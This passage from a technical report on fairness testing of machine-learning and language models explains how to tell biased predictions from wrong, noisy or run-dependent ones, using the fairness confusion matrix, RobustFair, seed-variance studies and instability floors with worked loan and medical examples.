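In the study mentioned earlier, Oliveira and colleagues found that when a language model looks up passages before answering, the search can change with the person described. They took 100 short texts for the system to classify by sentiment and added each of 21 descriptions of race, gender, sexual orientation or age to every text, which gave 2,100 pairs. For every text, the system fetched the four closest passages from about 140,000 online comments, some of which human annotators had labelled toxic.

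Adding the description changed the number of toxic passages in 599 pairs (28.5%). The final sentiment label changed in 18% of pairs for Mistral 7B, 30% for Llama 3.2 3B and 33% for Nemotron 8B. A tester who held the passages fixed and examined only the model would have missed the change in retrieval.

They also propose a score for how far the retrieved passages shift. The score is the average distance between numerical representations of the two sets of passages' meaning, plus the share of passages whose toxicity label differs. If the average distance is 0.8 and one label in four differs, the score is 1.05. They treat scores above 1.31 as critical, but this threshold is the 75th percentile of the scores they observed, so about a quarter of their pairs had to exceed it regardless of how serious the shifts were.

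The researchers conclude that retrieval bias is the main cause of the changed labels, because descriptions of race caused the most changes at both stages, followed by sexual orientation, gender and age. This matching order is weak evidence because the description is also included in the model's prompt, so the model may respond to it directly and produce the same order even if the passages had no effect. Each category's share also depends on how many of the 21 descriptions belong to it. In addition, Mistral's labels changed far less often than those of the other two models, although all three used the same retrieval system.

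A cleaner experiment would give the model the changed text with the passages retrieved for the original text. If the label still changed, retrieval could not be the cause. Adding an irrelevant description, such as the colour of the writer's coat, would also serve as a control.

### Developers' own bias tests

Developers of large language models commonly publish some results from their own bias tests in a system card, a document released with a model to describe its tests and risks. These results often come from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Romero-Arjona and colleagues cite o3-mini and Google's Gemma 2, both since superseded, as models evaluated on benchmarks for social stereotypes and hate speech. In one such benchmark, Winogender, the model must identify who "she" is in sentences like "The doctor told someone that she would be on vacation next week." A model that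 links "she" to the doctor less readily than it links "he" is relying on a stereotype about doctors.

A fixed benchmark is good for comparing versions of a model. If a new version does worse on the same questions under the same scoring rule, the developer has a reason to investigate before release. The developer can also run tests that outsiders cannot, such as tests on unreleased versions.

A good benchmark score is weak evidence about how a model treats its users. A model can work out who "she" refers to without error and still give different advice to users named Khadija and Teresa. Public benchmark questions may also end up in a model's training data, which can raise its score without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Developers also choose which benchmark results to publish.

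A bank that wants to use a language model to answer customers would learn most from a system card that describes paired tests on realistic requests. The card would report unequal help, stereotyped content and refusals separately. It would also include the prompts, identify the judge that scored the responses and give the judge's error rate. The bank would still have to test its own version, because the developer's tests don't cover the bank's instructions to the model or the documents the bank's system retrieves.

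## Telling a biased prediction from a wrong one

The loan network refuses a woman with an income of 31,000 dollars and approves an otherwise identical man. The refusal is also a mistake if she would have repaid the loan, but a causal discrimination test doesn't use that information.

Unlike an accuracy test, which compares an output with a label, a causal discrimination test checks whether two outputs are equal. Galhotra and colleagues describe that equality as the oracle, so the test needs no label.

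Each test misses faults that the other finds. Suppose the bank's files include a man who earned 31,000 dollars and repaid his loan. The network approves him, so the accuracy test passes. His female counterpart is not in the files, so only the causal test would reveal that the network refuses her. Now suppose another man in the files earned 25,000 dollars and also repaid. The network refuses both him and his counterpart, so the causal test passes although the network is wrong about him.

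A tester can run both tests and report a rate for each. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) does this for 18 language models that grade the work of call-centre staff, so that a model cannot look fairer merely by becoming less accurate. But the two rates don't show how often both faults affect the same person. If a model is right about 80% of people and treats 60% the same as their counterparts, the share of people for whom it does both could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

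### Accurate fairness

Li, Wu and Su (2022), in *Accurate Fairness*, join the two requirements in one condition. A classifier f is accurately fair to a person with unprotected features x, protected attribute a and label y if, for every possible value a′ of the attribute,

D(y, f(x, a′)) ≤ K × d((x, a), (x, a′))

D is the distance between two outputs and d is the distance between two people, as in the condition of Dwork and colleagues. The constant K sets how strict the condition is. A person is at distance 0 from themselves, so the prediction for them must equal their label. The prediction for a counterpart may differ from that label by at most K times the distance between the two people.

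For yes-or-no decisions D is either 0 or 1. An allowance below 1 therefore requires the correct answer for the counterpart too, and an allowance of 1 or more permits any answer. The strict version, accurate parity, drops the allowance:

y = f(x, a) = f(x, a′)

Li, Wu and Su also prove that accurate parity implies statistical parity and equal error rates. The proof covers an artificial population in which each person appears once with every value of the protected attribute and all the copies share one label, so the base rates are equal by construction. When base rates differ, even a perfect classifier can fail statistical parity.

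Their experiments show that this guarantees little for real groups. They trained networks for accurate fairness on census, credit and COMPAS data. On average, the gap between groups in favourable predictions fell from 4.5 to 0.3 percentage points in the artificial population but rose from 10.5 to 11.1 among the people actually in the data.

### The fairness confusion matrix

Li, Wu and Su sort predictions into four cells, which they call a fairness confusion matrix:

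| | Every counterpart gets the same prediction | At least one counterpart gets a different prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction matches the label | True fair | True biased |
| Prediction does not match the label | False fair | False biased |

The man who repaid on an income of 31,000 dollars is a true biased case, and the man who earned 25,000 dollars is a false fair case. If the first file had belonged to a woman who repaid, the same pair of decisions would have been false biased. When a decision is yes or no and both people share a label, one of two unequal decisions must be right, so whether the case is true biased or false biased depends only on whose file the bank holds.

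Counting the cells separately for men and women is therefore useful. If most true biased cases are creditworthy men and most false biased cases are creditworthy women, the network is withholding loans from women.

Three scores summarize the matrix. Fair-precision is the share of correct predictions that are also fair, and fair-recall is the share of fair predictions that are also correct:

fair-precision = true fair / (true fair + true biased)

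fair-recall = true fair / (true fair + false fair)

fair-F1 = 2 × fair-precision × fair-recall / (fair-precision + fair-recall)

Suppose a bank tests two models on the same 100 labelled applicants.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True fair | 80 | 50 |
| True biased | 0 | 30 |
| False fair | 20 | 10 |
| False biased | 0 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Fair-precision | 1.000 | 0.625 |
| Fair-recall | 0.800 | 0.833 |
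| Fair-F1 | 0.889 | 0.714 |

An accuracy test finds 20 wrong predictions in each model, so it cannot tell the models apart. A causal test finds no failures in model A and 40 in model B, but it misses model A's 20 wrong predictions. Model B has the higher fair-recall only because more of its mistakes are also biased.

Fair-F1 has the same weakness. It simplifies to

fair-F1 = 2 × true fair / (2 × true fair + true biased + false fair)

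and false biased cases do not appear in it at all. If model B's ten false fair cases became false biased, its fair-F1 would rise from 0.714 to 0.769, although the model would be no more accurate and would treat ten more people unequally. The four counts are more informative than the score.

The matrix also uses "fair" in a narrow sense. Suppose 50 of the applicants are women, 30 of these women are creditworthy, and model A's 20 mistakes are all refusals of creditworthy women because they work part-time. Changing the sex field doesn't change these decisions, so the matrix lists all 20 as false fair. Yet model A approves only a third of creditworthy women and every creditworthy man, which seriously violates equal opportunity. An engineer who treated the 20 mistakes as ordinary accuracy faults would miss a bug that counts as bias under a group condition.

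### How repairs move cases between cells

Li, Wu and Su applied the matrix to 68,191 records from Ctrip, a large online travel agency, to test whether customers who pay the same price for the same room get the same service recommendation, whatever their habits. The protected attributes were six habits, including how far ahead a customer usually books and the usual star rating of their hotels. The label was the type of room service.

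A three-layer neural network and a five-layer one were almost equally accurate, at 66.4% and 66.6%, but the first treated 41% of customers both accurately and fairly (its "true fair rate") and the second 28%. Across training runs, the five-layer network's true fair rate had a standard deviation of 14.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for its accuracy.

The figure is low partly because the definition is strict. A prediction counts as fair only if every counterpart gets the same prediction, and with six habits, each customer has many counterparts (63 even if each habit could only be "high" or "low").

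The researchers then retrained the networks with a method they call Siamese fairness. It runs several copies of a network side by side, one on the customer and the others on counterparts, and adjusts their shared weights so that all the outputs move towards the customer's label. These are the averages for the two networks:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True fair | 35% | 63% |
| True biased | 32% | 3% |
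| False fair | 9% | 30% |
| False biased | 24% | 4% |

After retraining, the share of customers whose recommendation did not depend on their habits rose from 44% to 93%. Accuracy fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.8%, so about a third of customers still got a wrong recommendation. Most of these wrong recommendations would have stayed the same if the customer's habits had been different, whereas before retraining most would have changed.

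The averages are consistent with biased correct predictions becoming fair and staying correct, and biased wrong predictions becoming fair but staying wrong, though they don't show which individuals' predictions changed. The first change is a clear gain, but the second satisfies the fairness condition without giving the customer a better recommendation. Li, Wu and Su accept that further progress has to come from more accurate classifiers.

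Their comparison with four earlier methods for reducing bias shows the same movement. These are averages for neural networks on the census, credit and COMPAS data:

| Method | True fair | True biased | False fair | False biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 4.4% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Siamese fairness | 86.7% | 0.8% | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| SenSeI | 84.8% | 0.3% | 14.6% | 0.3% |
| LFR | 76.1% | 5.3% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
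| iFair | 71.8% | 4.5% | 19.5% | 4.2% |
| SenSR | 54.9% | 9.9% | 27.3% | 7.9% |

All five methods increased the share of false fair predictions. SenSeI had the highest share of fair predictions, at 99.4%, so a tester who looked only at pairs would rank it first. But its accuracy was 85.1%, compared with 87.1% for the original networks and 87.4% for Siamese fairness.

### Searching for each kind of defect

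Filling in the matrix requires the correct label for every person tested. The search tools described earlier generate artificial applicants who have no such labels, so they can detect which applicants the network treats unequally but not which predictions are wrong. *RobustFair* uses one gradient search to look for both kinds of defect.

The gradient it uses is that of the loss, so it shows which changes to a feature would push a prediction away from the label. RobustFair computes one gradient for a person and another for a counterpart, and compares their signs feature by feature:

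| Signs of the two gradients | How the feature moves | Person's loss | Counterpart's loss | Defect sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | In the direction that raises the person's loss | Rises | Rises | False fair |
| Opposite | In the direction that lowers the person's loss | Falls | Rises | True biased |
| Opposite | In the direction that raises the person's loss | Rises | Falls | False biased |

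For a man who repaid his loan, a higher income raises both his score and his female counterpart's, so lowering it increases both losses and may lead the network to refuse both wrongly. If extra savings raise his score but lower hers, adding savings makes the prediction more accurate for him and less accurate for her, which can lead to a true biased case. Removing savings has the opposite effect.

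RobustFair thus looks for biased cases by changing the opposite-sign features that ADF leaves alone.

The researchers compared RobustFair with two other fairness testers, ADF and EIDIG, and with four attacks that try to make predictions wrong. Each tool started from 100 seeds in each of four datasets. The researchers report that RobustFair found 2.2 to 7.8 times as many biased instances as the average of ADF and EIDIG. EIDIG did badly in this experiment, which lowered the average. RobustFair found 1.3 to 5.2 times as many as ADF alone.

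| Data | Biased inputs found by RobustFair | Biased inputs found by ADF |
|---|---|---|
| Census | 9,478 of 14,209 (67%) | 2,091 of 2,366 (88%) |
| Bank marketing | 4,746 of 10,001 (47%) | 3,653 of 4,494 (81%) |
| COMPAS | 5,214 of 7,721 (68%) | 1,211 of 2,048 (59%) |
| German credit | 4,760 of 6,303 (76%) | 909 of 1,048 (87%) |

RobustFair also generated two to six times as many inputs as ADF, because it follows three directions and ADF follows only one. ADF had the higher success rate on three of the four datasets. The experiment therefore supports the claim that RobustFair finds more biased inputs from the same seeds, but not the claim that its attempts succeed more often.

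The larger claim that RobustFair found 4.8 to 15.9 times as many inputs with either kind of defect is even weaker, because the researchers counted only the defects each rival method was designed to find. They left out any biased predictions found by an accuracy attack and any wrong ones found by ADF.

A later check of all the inputs for both defects showed that APGD, an accuracy attack, had produced an average of 2,067 biased inputs per dataset, slightly more than ADF's 2,043. Counting inputs with any defect, RobustFair had 7,726, APGD 3,079 and ADF 2,063. RobustFair's lead is smaller on this count but still substantial, at 2.5 times APGD's total and 3.7 times ADF's.

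The counts of wrong predictions have a deeper problem, because nobody knows the right answer for an applicant the search has made up. RobustFair infers it from the tested network. It first estimates the loss for the new applicant:

estimated loss = original loss + gradient × change in features

It then looks for the label that would give this loss, given the network's prediction for the new applicant.

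Suppose an applicant who repaid has label 1 and a score of 0.60, so the squared error is 0.16. Each thousand dollars of income adds 0.03 to the score, so the gradient of the loss is −0.024 per thousand dollars. If the search cuts the income by 5,000 dollars, the score drops to 0.45 and the estimated loss is 0.16 + 5 × 0.024 = 0.28. At that score, a label of either 0.98 or −0.08 would give a loss of 0.28, and RobustFair takes 0.98 because it is closer to the original 1.

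The result was bound to be close to 1. The gradient is computed with the original label, so the estimated loss is roughly the network's loss if the label had stayed the same. Solving for the label then gives back the original plus a small approximation error. The calculation uses no evidence about whether people with 5,000 dollars less income repay their loans.

This affects the split between true and false predictions, but not the number of biased ones, because checking whether two outputs differ requires no label. The false fair and false biased counts are also hard to compare between tools, because a group of other models labelled ADF's and EIDIG's inputs.

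### Keeping the label valid when the input changes

Li, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness*, apply the four cells to text but treat the label differently. Their tool, RIFair, replaces words only with others that preserve the meaning, and they explicitly assume that these replacements don't change the correct label. A separate language model checks that the meaning is preserved by testing whether each word and its replacement imply each other.

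RIFair can target one combination of accuracy and fairness at a time. The researchers tested four language classifiers and measured how often each withstood an attack. When RIFair tried to make both predictions in a pair wrong in the same way, the classifiers averaged 0.94 for fairness and 0.71 for accuracy. When it tried to keep one prediction right and change the other, they averaged 0.82 for fairness and 0.93 for accuracy. A tester who measured only fairness would have thought the classifiers largely robust to the first attack, as would a tester who measured only accuracy for the second.

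On census records written out as text, the classifiers withstood 69% of attacks with a strict check on meaning and 51% with a weaker check based on the similarity of numerical representations. But the weaker check allowed replacements such as "Guangzhou" for "China", so some of the extra failures may come from a change in the record's meaning rather than a faulty classifier.

RIFair is meant to separate biased predictions from wrong ones, but it can blur the two by giving the paired texts different synonyms, so that a man "discusses" something and his female counterpart "chats" about it. This raised the rate of pairs with one right and one wrong prediction from 7.9% to 18.0% for one type of attack and from 6.5% to 19.5% for another. These texts differ in an ordinary word as well as in gender, and the word alone may explain the different predictions. The lower rates come from pairs with identical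 synonyms, so they are closer to a measure of causal discrimination.

### When two counterparts have different right answers

The fairness confusion matrix gives each counterpart the original person's label. In the RobustFair experiment on census data, the protected attributes were sex, age and race, with 2, 71 and 5 possible values, so each person had 710 versions. Using the matrix meant assuming that all 710 had the same income label. That is doubtful for age, since few people earn the same at 20 as at 50.

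The assumption can be false in medicine. The World Health Organization's *Guideline on haemoglobin cutoffs to define anaemia in individuals and populations* (2024) sets cutoffs for anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin in the blood. Guideline Central's summary, *Haemoglobin Cutoffs to Define Anaemia in Individuals and Populations*, gives them as below 130 grams per litre for men and below 120 for women who are not pregnant. A man with 125 grams per litre therefore has anaemia, while a woman with the same level does not. Both patients are realistic, so a better generator of counterparts would not solve the problem.

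Suppose a tester runs two diagnostic programs on 50 men and 50 non-pregnant women, all with a haemoglobin level of 125 g/L. The first program uses the cutoff for each sex, 130 for men and 120 for women, and diagnoses all 100 patients correctly. Changing a patient's sex changes every diagnosis, so the matrix lists 100 true biased cases and the program's fair-F1 is 0. The second program uses 130 for everyone. It is right about the men but wrongly diagnoses all 50 women with anaemia, which gives it 50 true fair cases, 50 false fair cases and a fair-F1 of 0.67. Fair-F1 therefore ranks the second program higher, even though it misdiagnoses every woman and the first program makes no mistakes.

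The remedy is to give each version of the patient its own label, y(x, a) for the patient and y(x, a′) for the counterpart. The test then passes if

f(x, a) = y(x, a) and f(x, a′) = y(x, a′)

If both predictions are wrong, the program has an accuracy fault. If only one is wrong, the program serves one sex worse than the other. By this rule, the program with separate cutoffs passes every test, and the one with a single cutoff is biased against women, although it never uses the patient's sex.

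This oracle needs a label for someone who does not exist, which the causal test was designed to avoid. A tester can supply one if experts have written down a rule. For example, doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives the formula that specialists introduced in 2021. For creatinine levels of 0.9 milligrams per decilitre or more, it reduces to

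filtration rate = 142 × (creatinine / κ)<sup>−1.2</sup> × 0.9938<sup>age</sup> × 1.012 if female

where κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women. At age 60 and a creatinine level of 1.2, the result is about 69 for a man and 52 for a woman. For a man of 30 it is about 83. A program that ignored sex or age could not match these values.

Race is different because the widely used 2009 version of the formula included whether a patient was Black, and the 2021 version does not. A program that gives Black patients a different estimate from the same blood test result would have agreed with the standard formula before the change but no longer does. The tester therefore has to decide for each attribute whether the right answer may depend on it, and revisit that decision when the medical evidence changes.

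### Tests that expect different answers

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. They then built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions but not in the other half.

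In one question, a shop bans headwear for its staff, and the task is to pick the item it could refuse to let a job applicant wear. The answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because American law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice.

They use two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions in the first half on which the model draws the right distinction. Contextual awareness penalizes distinctions where none is due:

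contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

A is the number of correct distinctions the model makes in the first half, and W is the number of questions in the second half on which it wrongly picks one group. A model that always distinguishes may do well on A but will do badly on W.

In tests in late 2024, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness benchmarks, where 1 is perfect, but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new scores. Instructions to avoid bias usually reduced difference awareness. Some models first answered correctly that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but changed their answer to neither sex when told to be fair. An ordinary paired test could count that change as an improvement.

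Four of the eight sets contain questions about facts, such as law and employment statistics. The other four contain questions that depend on values, such as whether an occupation should make a greater effort to recruit from a particular group. A model that "fails" a question about values may reflect a different view from the researchers', so Wang, Phan and colleagues advise against averaging results across the sets.

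*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) leaves out the factual questions because a wrong answer could mean either that the model fails to recognize a relevant difference between groups or that it lacks the factual knowledge. A tester could separate the two causes by first asking for the fact on its own.

When no rule gives the right answers, people can judge them. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) wrote or generated 323 pairs of medical questions that differ only in a person's identity or circumstances. Raters compared the answers to each pair for bias instead of checking that they matched. One of the six kinds of bias they looked for was information that is inaccurate for some groups, such as telling young people they are not at risk of joint disease. This is both an accuracy fault and a bias bug, and a rater can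 spot it in a single answer.

Human judgment is a less certain oracle than an equality check. When raters judged one set of answers from Google's Med-PaLM 2, an older medical model, one at a time, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of ratings and health equity specialists in 22.0%. A tester who relies on raters therefore has to report who they were.

No formula or expert can determine whether a loan applicant's counterpart would have repaid. Copying the label is a guess about a person who never borrowed, so even though a man with the same record repaid, the bank cannot be sure that it was wrong to refuse the woman at 31,000 dollars. But it can be sure that the network broke the fairness condition, which would apply even if men and women with the same records repaid at different rates.

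## Telling a biased model from a noisy or poorly trained one

Suppose the bank runs the loan network on its whole test set and finds that the network refuses 25% of creditworthy women and 10% of creditworthy men. Each of these refusals is an accuracy fault, because the label shows that the applicant repaid. The gap of 15 percentage points also violates equal opportunity, so it is a bias bug if the bank requires that condition. When a fairness condition compares error rates between groups, the two kinds of fault overlap, because the unfairness consists of accuracy faults that affect one group more often.

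The gap alone isn't enough to identify its cause, and the possible causes need different fixes. The bank may have too few women's files, a network too simple to fit them, or features that predict repayment less well for women. The gap may also come from chance in the training run, or from labels that record past prejudice.

Chance in the test set is the easiest explanation to check, so it comes first. If the 25% and 10% come from 100 creditworthy applicants of each sex, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 5 to 25 points. With 20 of each, the interval would include zero.

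### A borderline case from image classification

*Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* (Tian, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) uses "bias" for errors that may or may not be bias bugs. Its tool, DeepInspect, looks for two kinds of error that affect whole classes of images. In a confusion error, the classifier mixes up two classes, such as skiers and mountains. In a bias error, it treats two classes differently in the presence of a third. In the paper's example, a classifier often labels a man with a baby as a woman.

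DeepInspect needs no labels. It runs images through the network, groups them by predicted class and records how often each class activates each neuron. The distance Δ between two classes measures how much these activation rates differ. The bias between classes a and b with respect to a third class c is

bias(a, b, c) = |Δ(c, a) − Δ(c, b)| / (Δ(c, a) + Δ(c, b))

If "baby" is at distance 0.4 from "woman" and 0.6 from "man", the score is (0.6 − 0.4) / (0.6 + 0.4), or 0.2. DeepInspect averages a pair's scores over all third classes and reports the pair if the average is above a threshold. On average, 66.8% of the bias errors it reported were correct.

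The formula works just as well for objects such as buses and trucks. If a classifier associates traffic lights more closely with buses than with trucks, it may mislabel some trucks, which is an ordinary accuracy problem. Mislabelling men who hold babies is also an accuracy problem, but it becomes a bias bug if the classifier is required to recognize men and women equally well in the same setting.

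### Splitting an error gap into bias, variance and noise

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) shows how to divide an error gap by cause. The paper uses "bias" in its statistical sense, unrelated to prejudice, so this report calls it "statistical bias".

Imagine that the bank trains the same kind of network many times, each time on a fresh sample of loan files. Three quantities then describe its predictions for applicants with a given file:

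- Noise is the chance that the best possible prediction from that file is wrong, because people with identical files do not all repay.
- Statistical bias is 1 if most of the networks make a different prediction from the best one, and 0 otherwise.
- Variance is the share of networks that disagree with the majority.

If q is the share of networks that make the best prediction, the average error is

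error = (2q − 1) × noise + statistical bias ± variance

Variance increases the error when the majority of networks makes the best prediction. Otherwise it reduces the error, because the networks that disagree with the majority then make the best prediction.

Suppose 90% of applicants with a certain file repay their loans. The best prediction is then "lend", and the noise is 0.1. If 80% of the networks predict "lend", the statistical bias is 0 and the variance is 0.2, so the error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.26, or 26%. If 30% predict "lend", the statistical bias is 1 and the variance is 0.3, so the error is −0.4 × 0.1 + 1 − 0.3 = 0.66, or 66%.

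Averaging each term over all the men and all the women splits the gap between them. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Source of error | Women | Men | Gap in points | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical bias | 6% | 2% | 4 | A different model, usually a more flexible one |
| Variance | 10% | 4% | 6 | More training files, especially from women |
| Noise | 8% | 6% | 2 | Features that predict women's repayment better |
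| Total | 24% | 12% | 12 | |

Each cause needs its own remedy. If women's repayment depends on something the bank never records, such as years of paying rent on time, a larger network or more files won't supply it. Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that when noise differs between groups, a model can close the gap on average only by using new information or by predicting less well than it could for some people. They argue that most methods for enforcing equal error rates do the latter, and that this is hard to justify in a hospital.

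To find out whether more data would help, they train on samples of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's error:

error = α × n<sup>−β</sup> + δ

Here n is the number of training files and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If α is 2, β is 0.5 and δ is 0.10, the error is 16.3% with 1,000 files and 12% with 10,000, but it never falls below 10%.

On census data, a classifier that predicts high incomes missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap in this error rate by 40%. According to the fitted curves, unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in this rate and about 8 points in the false positive rate.

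The remaining gap was concentrated among executives and managers, where the classifier missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In other jobs, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. Chen, Johansson and Sontag suggest that the recorded features explain managers' pay better for men, and that finer job categories might help.

In a model that predicts deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients, the error rate for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% depending on ethnic group. White patients made up 71% of the data but did not get the most accurate predictions, so a group's size alone does not determine how accurate a model is for it.

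The method's weak point is measuring each part of the error. A tester can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data, but separating noise from statistical bias is hard when records have many features. On the census data, the estimated noise for men was 4% or less with one method and 10% or more with another. Both methods gave higher estimates for men than for women, so they may show which group is harder to predict, but not by how much.

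### Identical training runs with different results

Networks trained on the same data can also vary. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the files, so two runs with the same seed should in principle produce the same network.

Training runs with the same setup often do not produce the same network. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and processors working in parallel do not always add in the same order. Over thousands of updates, these tiny differences can lead to different networks.

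In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) measured how much fairness varies between repeated training runs. They trained image classifiers with 27 techniques, 22 of which were meant to reduce bias, and ran each technique 16 times with the same data, settings and seed. In the most extreme of 189 results, the gap in favourable predictions between groups was 27.3% in one run and 39.9% in another, a difference of 12.6 points. For another technique, the same measure varied by less than 0.1 points.

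Small variations between runs can decide whether a model passes a fairness test. Two identical runs of one technique scored 17.9% and 20.4% on a measure of disparate impact, on either side of a 20% limit that had featured in an American legal case.

Such variation can also make a repair look successful when it is not. In one pair of runs, bias amplification (how far a model exaggerates imbalances in its training data) was 6.1% with a mitigation method and 7.8% without it. But over all 16 runs, it averaged 8.7% with the method and 7.4% without, so the method made the problem worse. Qian and colleagues found that a lucky pair of runs could mislead a researcher in this way in 14 of 154 comparisons. Only 11 of the 32 deep learning fairness papers they surveyed had used more than one run.

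When the seed varies too, the differences appear to come mainly from the order of the training data. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) traces this to groups with few records in the data. The model's predictions about these groups are less certain, so the examples used in the last few training updates can change those predictions in either direction.

Normal accuracy checks can miss large differences between training runs of the same model. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model with six different random seeds. The share of words the model got wrong differed between seeds by only 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those used in training, but by 8.57 points on a more varied collection of volunteers' recordings. The seed that did best on the familiar recordings did worst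 on the varied ones.

The random seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the error gap between ethnic groups. How strongly the model compresses audio, a design choice the researchers expected to affect fairness, accounted for only 8.3%. For age and gender, however, compression accounted for about 90%. Roughly doubling the training data and making it more varied removed most of the seed's dominance.

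Ginjala and colleagues turn the spread into a rule for comparing two systems. They divide the difference in error rate between the worst-served and best-served groups by the overall error rate. Across seeds, this score had a standard deviation of 0.108. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, so a difference must exceed

1.96 × √2 × 0.108 ≈ 0.30

before a tester can attribute it to anything except the seed. With only six seeds behind it, the 0.30 is itself a rough figure, and it applies only to this model and training set.

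If the network a bank uses has a gap of 39.9%, its customers are affected by that full gap, even if it arose by chance in training. Repeated training runs show whether the gap comes from the training method or from one unlucky run. If the cause is an unlucky run, retraining may be enough to fix it.

### Decisions that depend on the training run

Retraining a model can change its decisions about individuals even when its averages stay steady. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 simple models on different resamples of the COMPAS records. All 100 predicted that one defendant would reoffend, but they split evenly on another, whose result would depend on which model a court happened to pick.

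Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two of the models agree about a person. If B models vote, B<sub>0</sub> for one answer and B<sub>1</sub> for the other, then

self-consistency = 1 − 2B<sub>0</sub>B<sub>1</sub> / (B(B − 1))

With 101 models, a 101-to-0 vote scores 1 and a 51-to-50 vote scores 0.495. For one type of model on the COMPAS records, about half of the defendants scored below 0.7, and nearly a quarter scored close to 0.5.

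Cooper and colleagues argue that this arbitrariness distorts fairness research. They let the 101 models vote and output a prediction only when self-consistency is at least 0.75, which requires 87 models to agree. The groups' error rates were then close to equal in nearly all their tasks, even without a method for improving fairness. They conclude that much of the unfairness reported on these benchmarks comes from testing only one or a few models.

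The COMPAS results support part of this. The gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants was 2.1 points on average for individual models, 3.0 for voting with abstention, and 1.8 when each voter was itself a group of models. The gap was therefore already small on average without abstention, and the gaps for single models fall above and below that average. These are new models trained on the records, so the result does not contradict ProPublica's findings about the scores COMPAS produced.

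The type of model mentioned above would abstain on almost half of the COMPAS defendants. A judge would still have to decide about them, and could do so unfairly, but the model's error rates cover only the defendants for whom it makes a prediction.

Arbitrariness can also be unfair. On the census data, the models' predictions conflicted more often for men than for women, and a gap in error rates remained after voting. Chen, Johansson and Sontag's curves also predicted a lasting gap on census data, so variance does not fully explain the gap, at least on that data.

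### Control changes

A paired test can also mistake fragility for bias, as with the applicant whose decision depended on 67 dollars of income. The control is a second change, of about the same size, to something that should not matter. The tester compares the two flip rates, meaning the shares of decisions that change:

excess = flip rate for the protected change − flip rate for the control change

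The bank could add a column of coin tosses to its loan files, retrain the loan network, and flip that field just as it flips sex. Suppose changing sex alters 300 of 10,000 decisions. If changing the coin toss alters 20, the excess is 2.8 percentage points and sex clearly matters. If it alters 290, the excess is only 0.1 percentage points, and the network responds about as strongly to a meaningless field as to sex. Making the network less sensitive to small changes would then be a better repair than removing information about sex.

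Testing a language model requires an additional control, because the model usually picks its words partly at random and can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested language models that make a series of decisions about a patient, such as whether to admit them or prescribe an opioid. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times without changing anything. Their main model's decisions differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons between runs of the same case, or 8.7%. This is the model's instability floor, the rate at which its decisions can be expected to flip when a patient's demographics are changed but the change has no effect.

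The floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. For the main model, it was 2.2% for decisions about sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for decisions about advising caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. A tester therefore cannot reuse a floor measured on another model or question.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also show why subtracting the floor is not enough. If the model recommends a treatment with probability p for men and p′ for women, then

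expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (p′ − p)<sup>2</sup>

where the floors are 2p(1 − p) and 2p′(1 − p′). Suppose a model recommends a drug to 10% of men and 20% of women with the same symptoms. The floors are 18% and 32%, with an average of 25%, and the expected flip rate is 26%. Women get the drug twice as often, but the flip rate rises by only one point.

The tester can see the difference by counting the flips in each direction. In 1,000 pairs, the woman alone gets the drug in about 180 (0.2 × 0.9) and the man alone in about 80 (0.1 × 0.8). If sex had no effect, the two counts would be roughly equal. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the floor for both versions of the patient, reporting it separately for each decision, and testing the direction of the flips. The tester should also use the settings of the deployed system. Turning off random word choice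 removed the floor in three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer, but a model they reached over the internet still contradicted itself in 2.3% of comparisons.

Repeating a prompt measures only the randomness in a model's output. A model may also be sensitive to wording, and any demographic change alters the wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference is about seven questions, which chance can easily explain.

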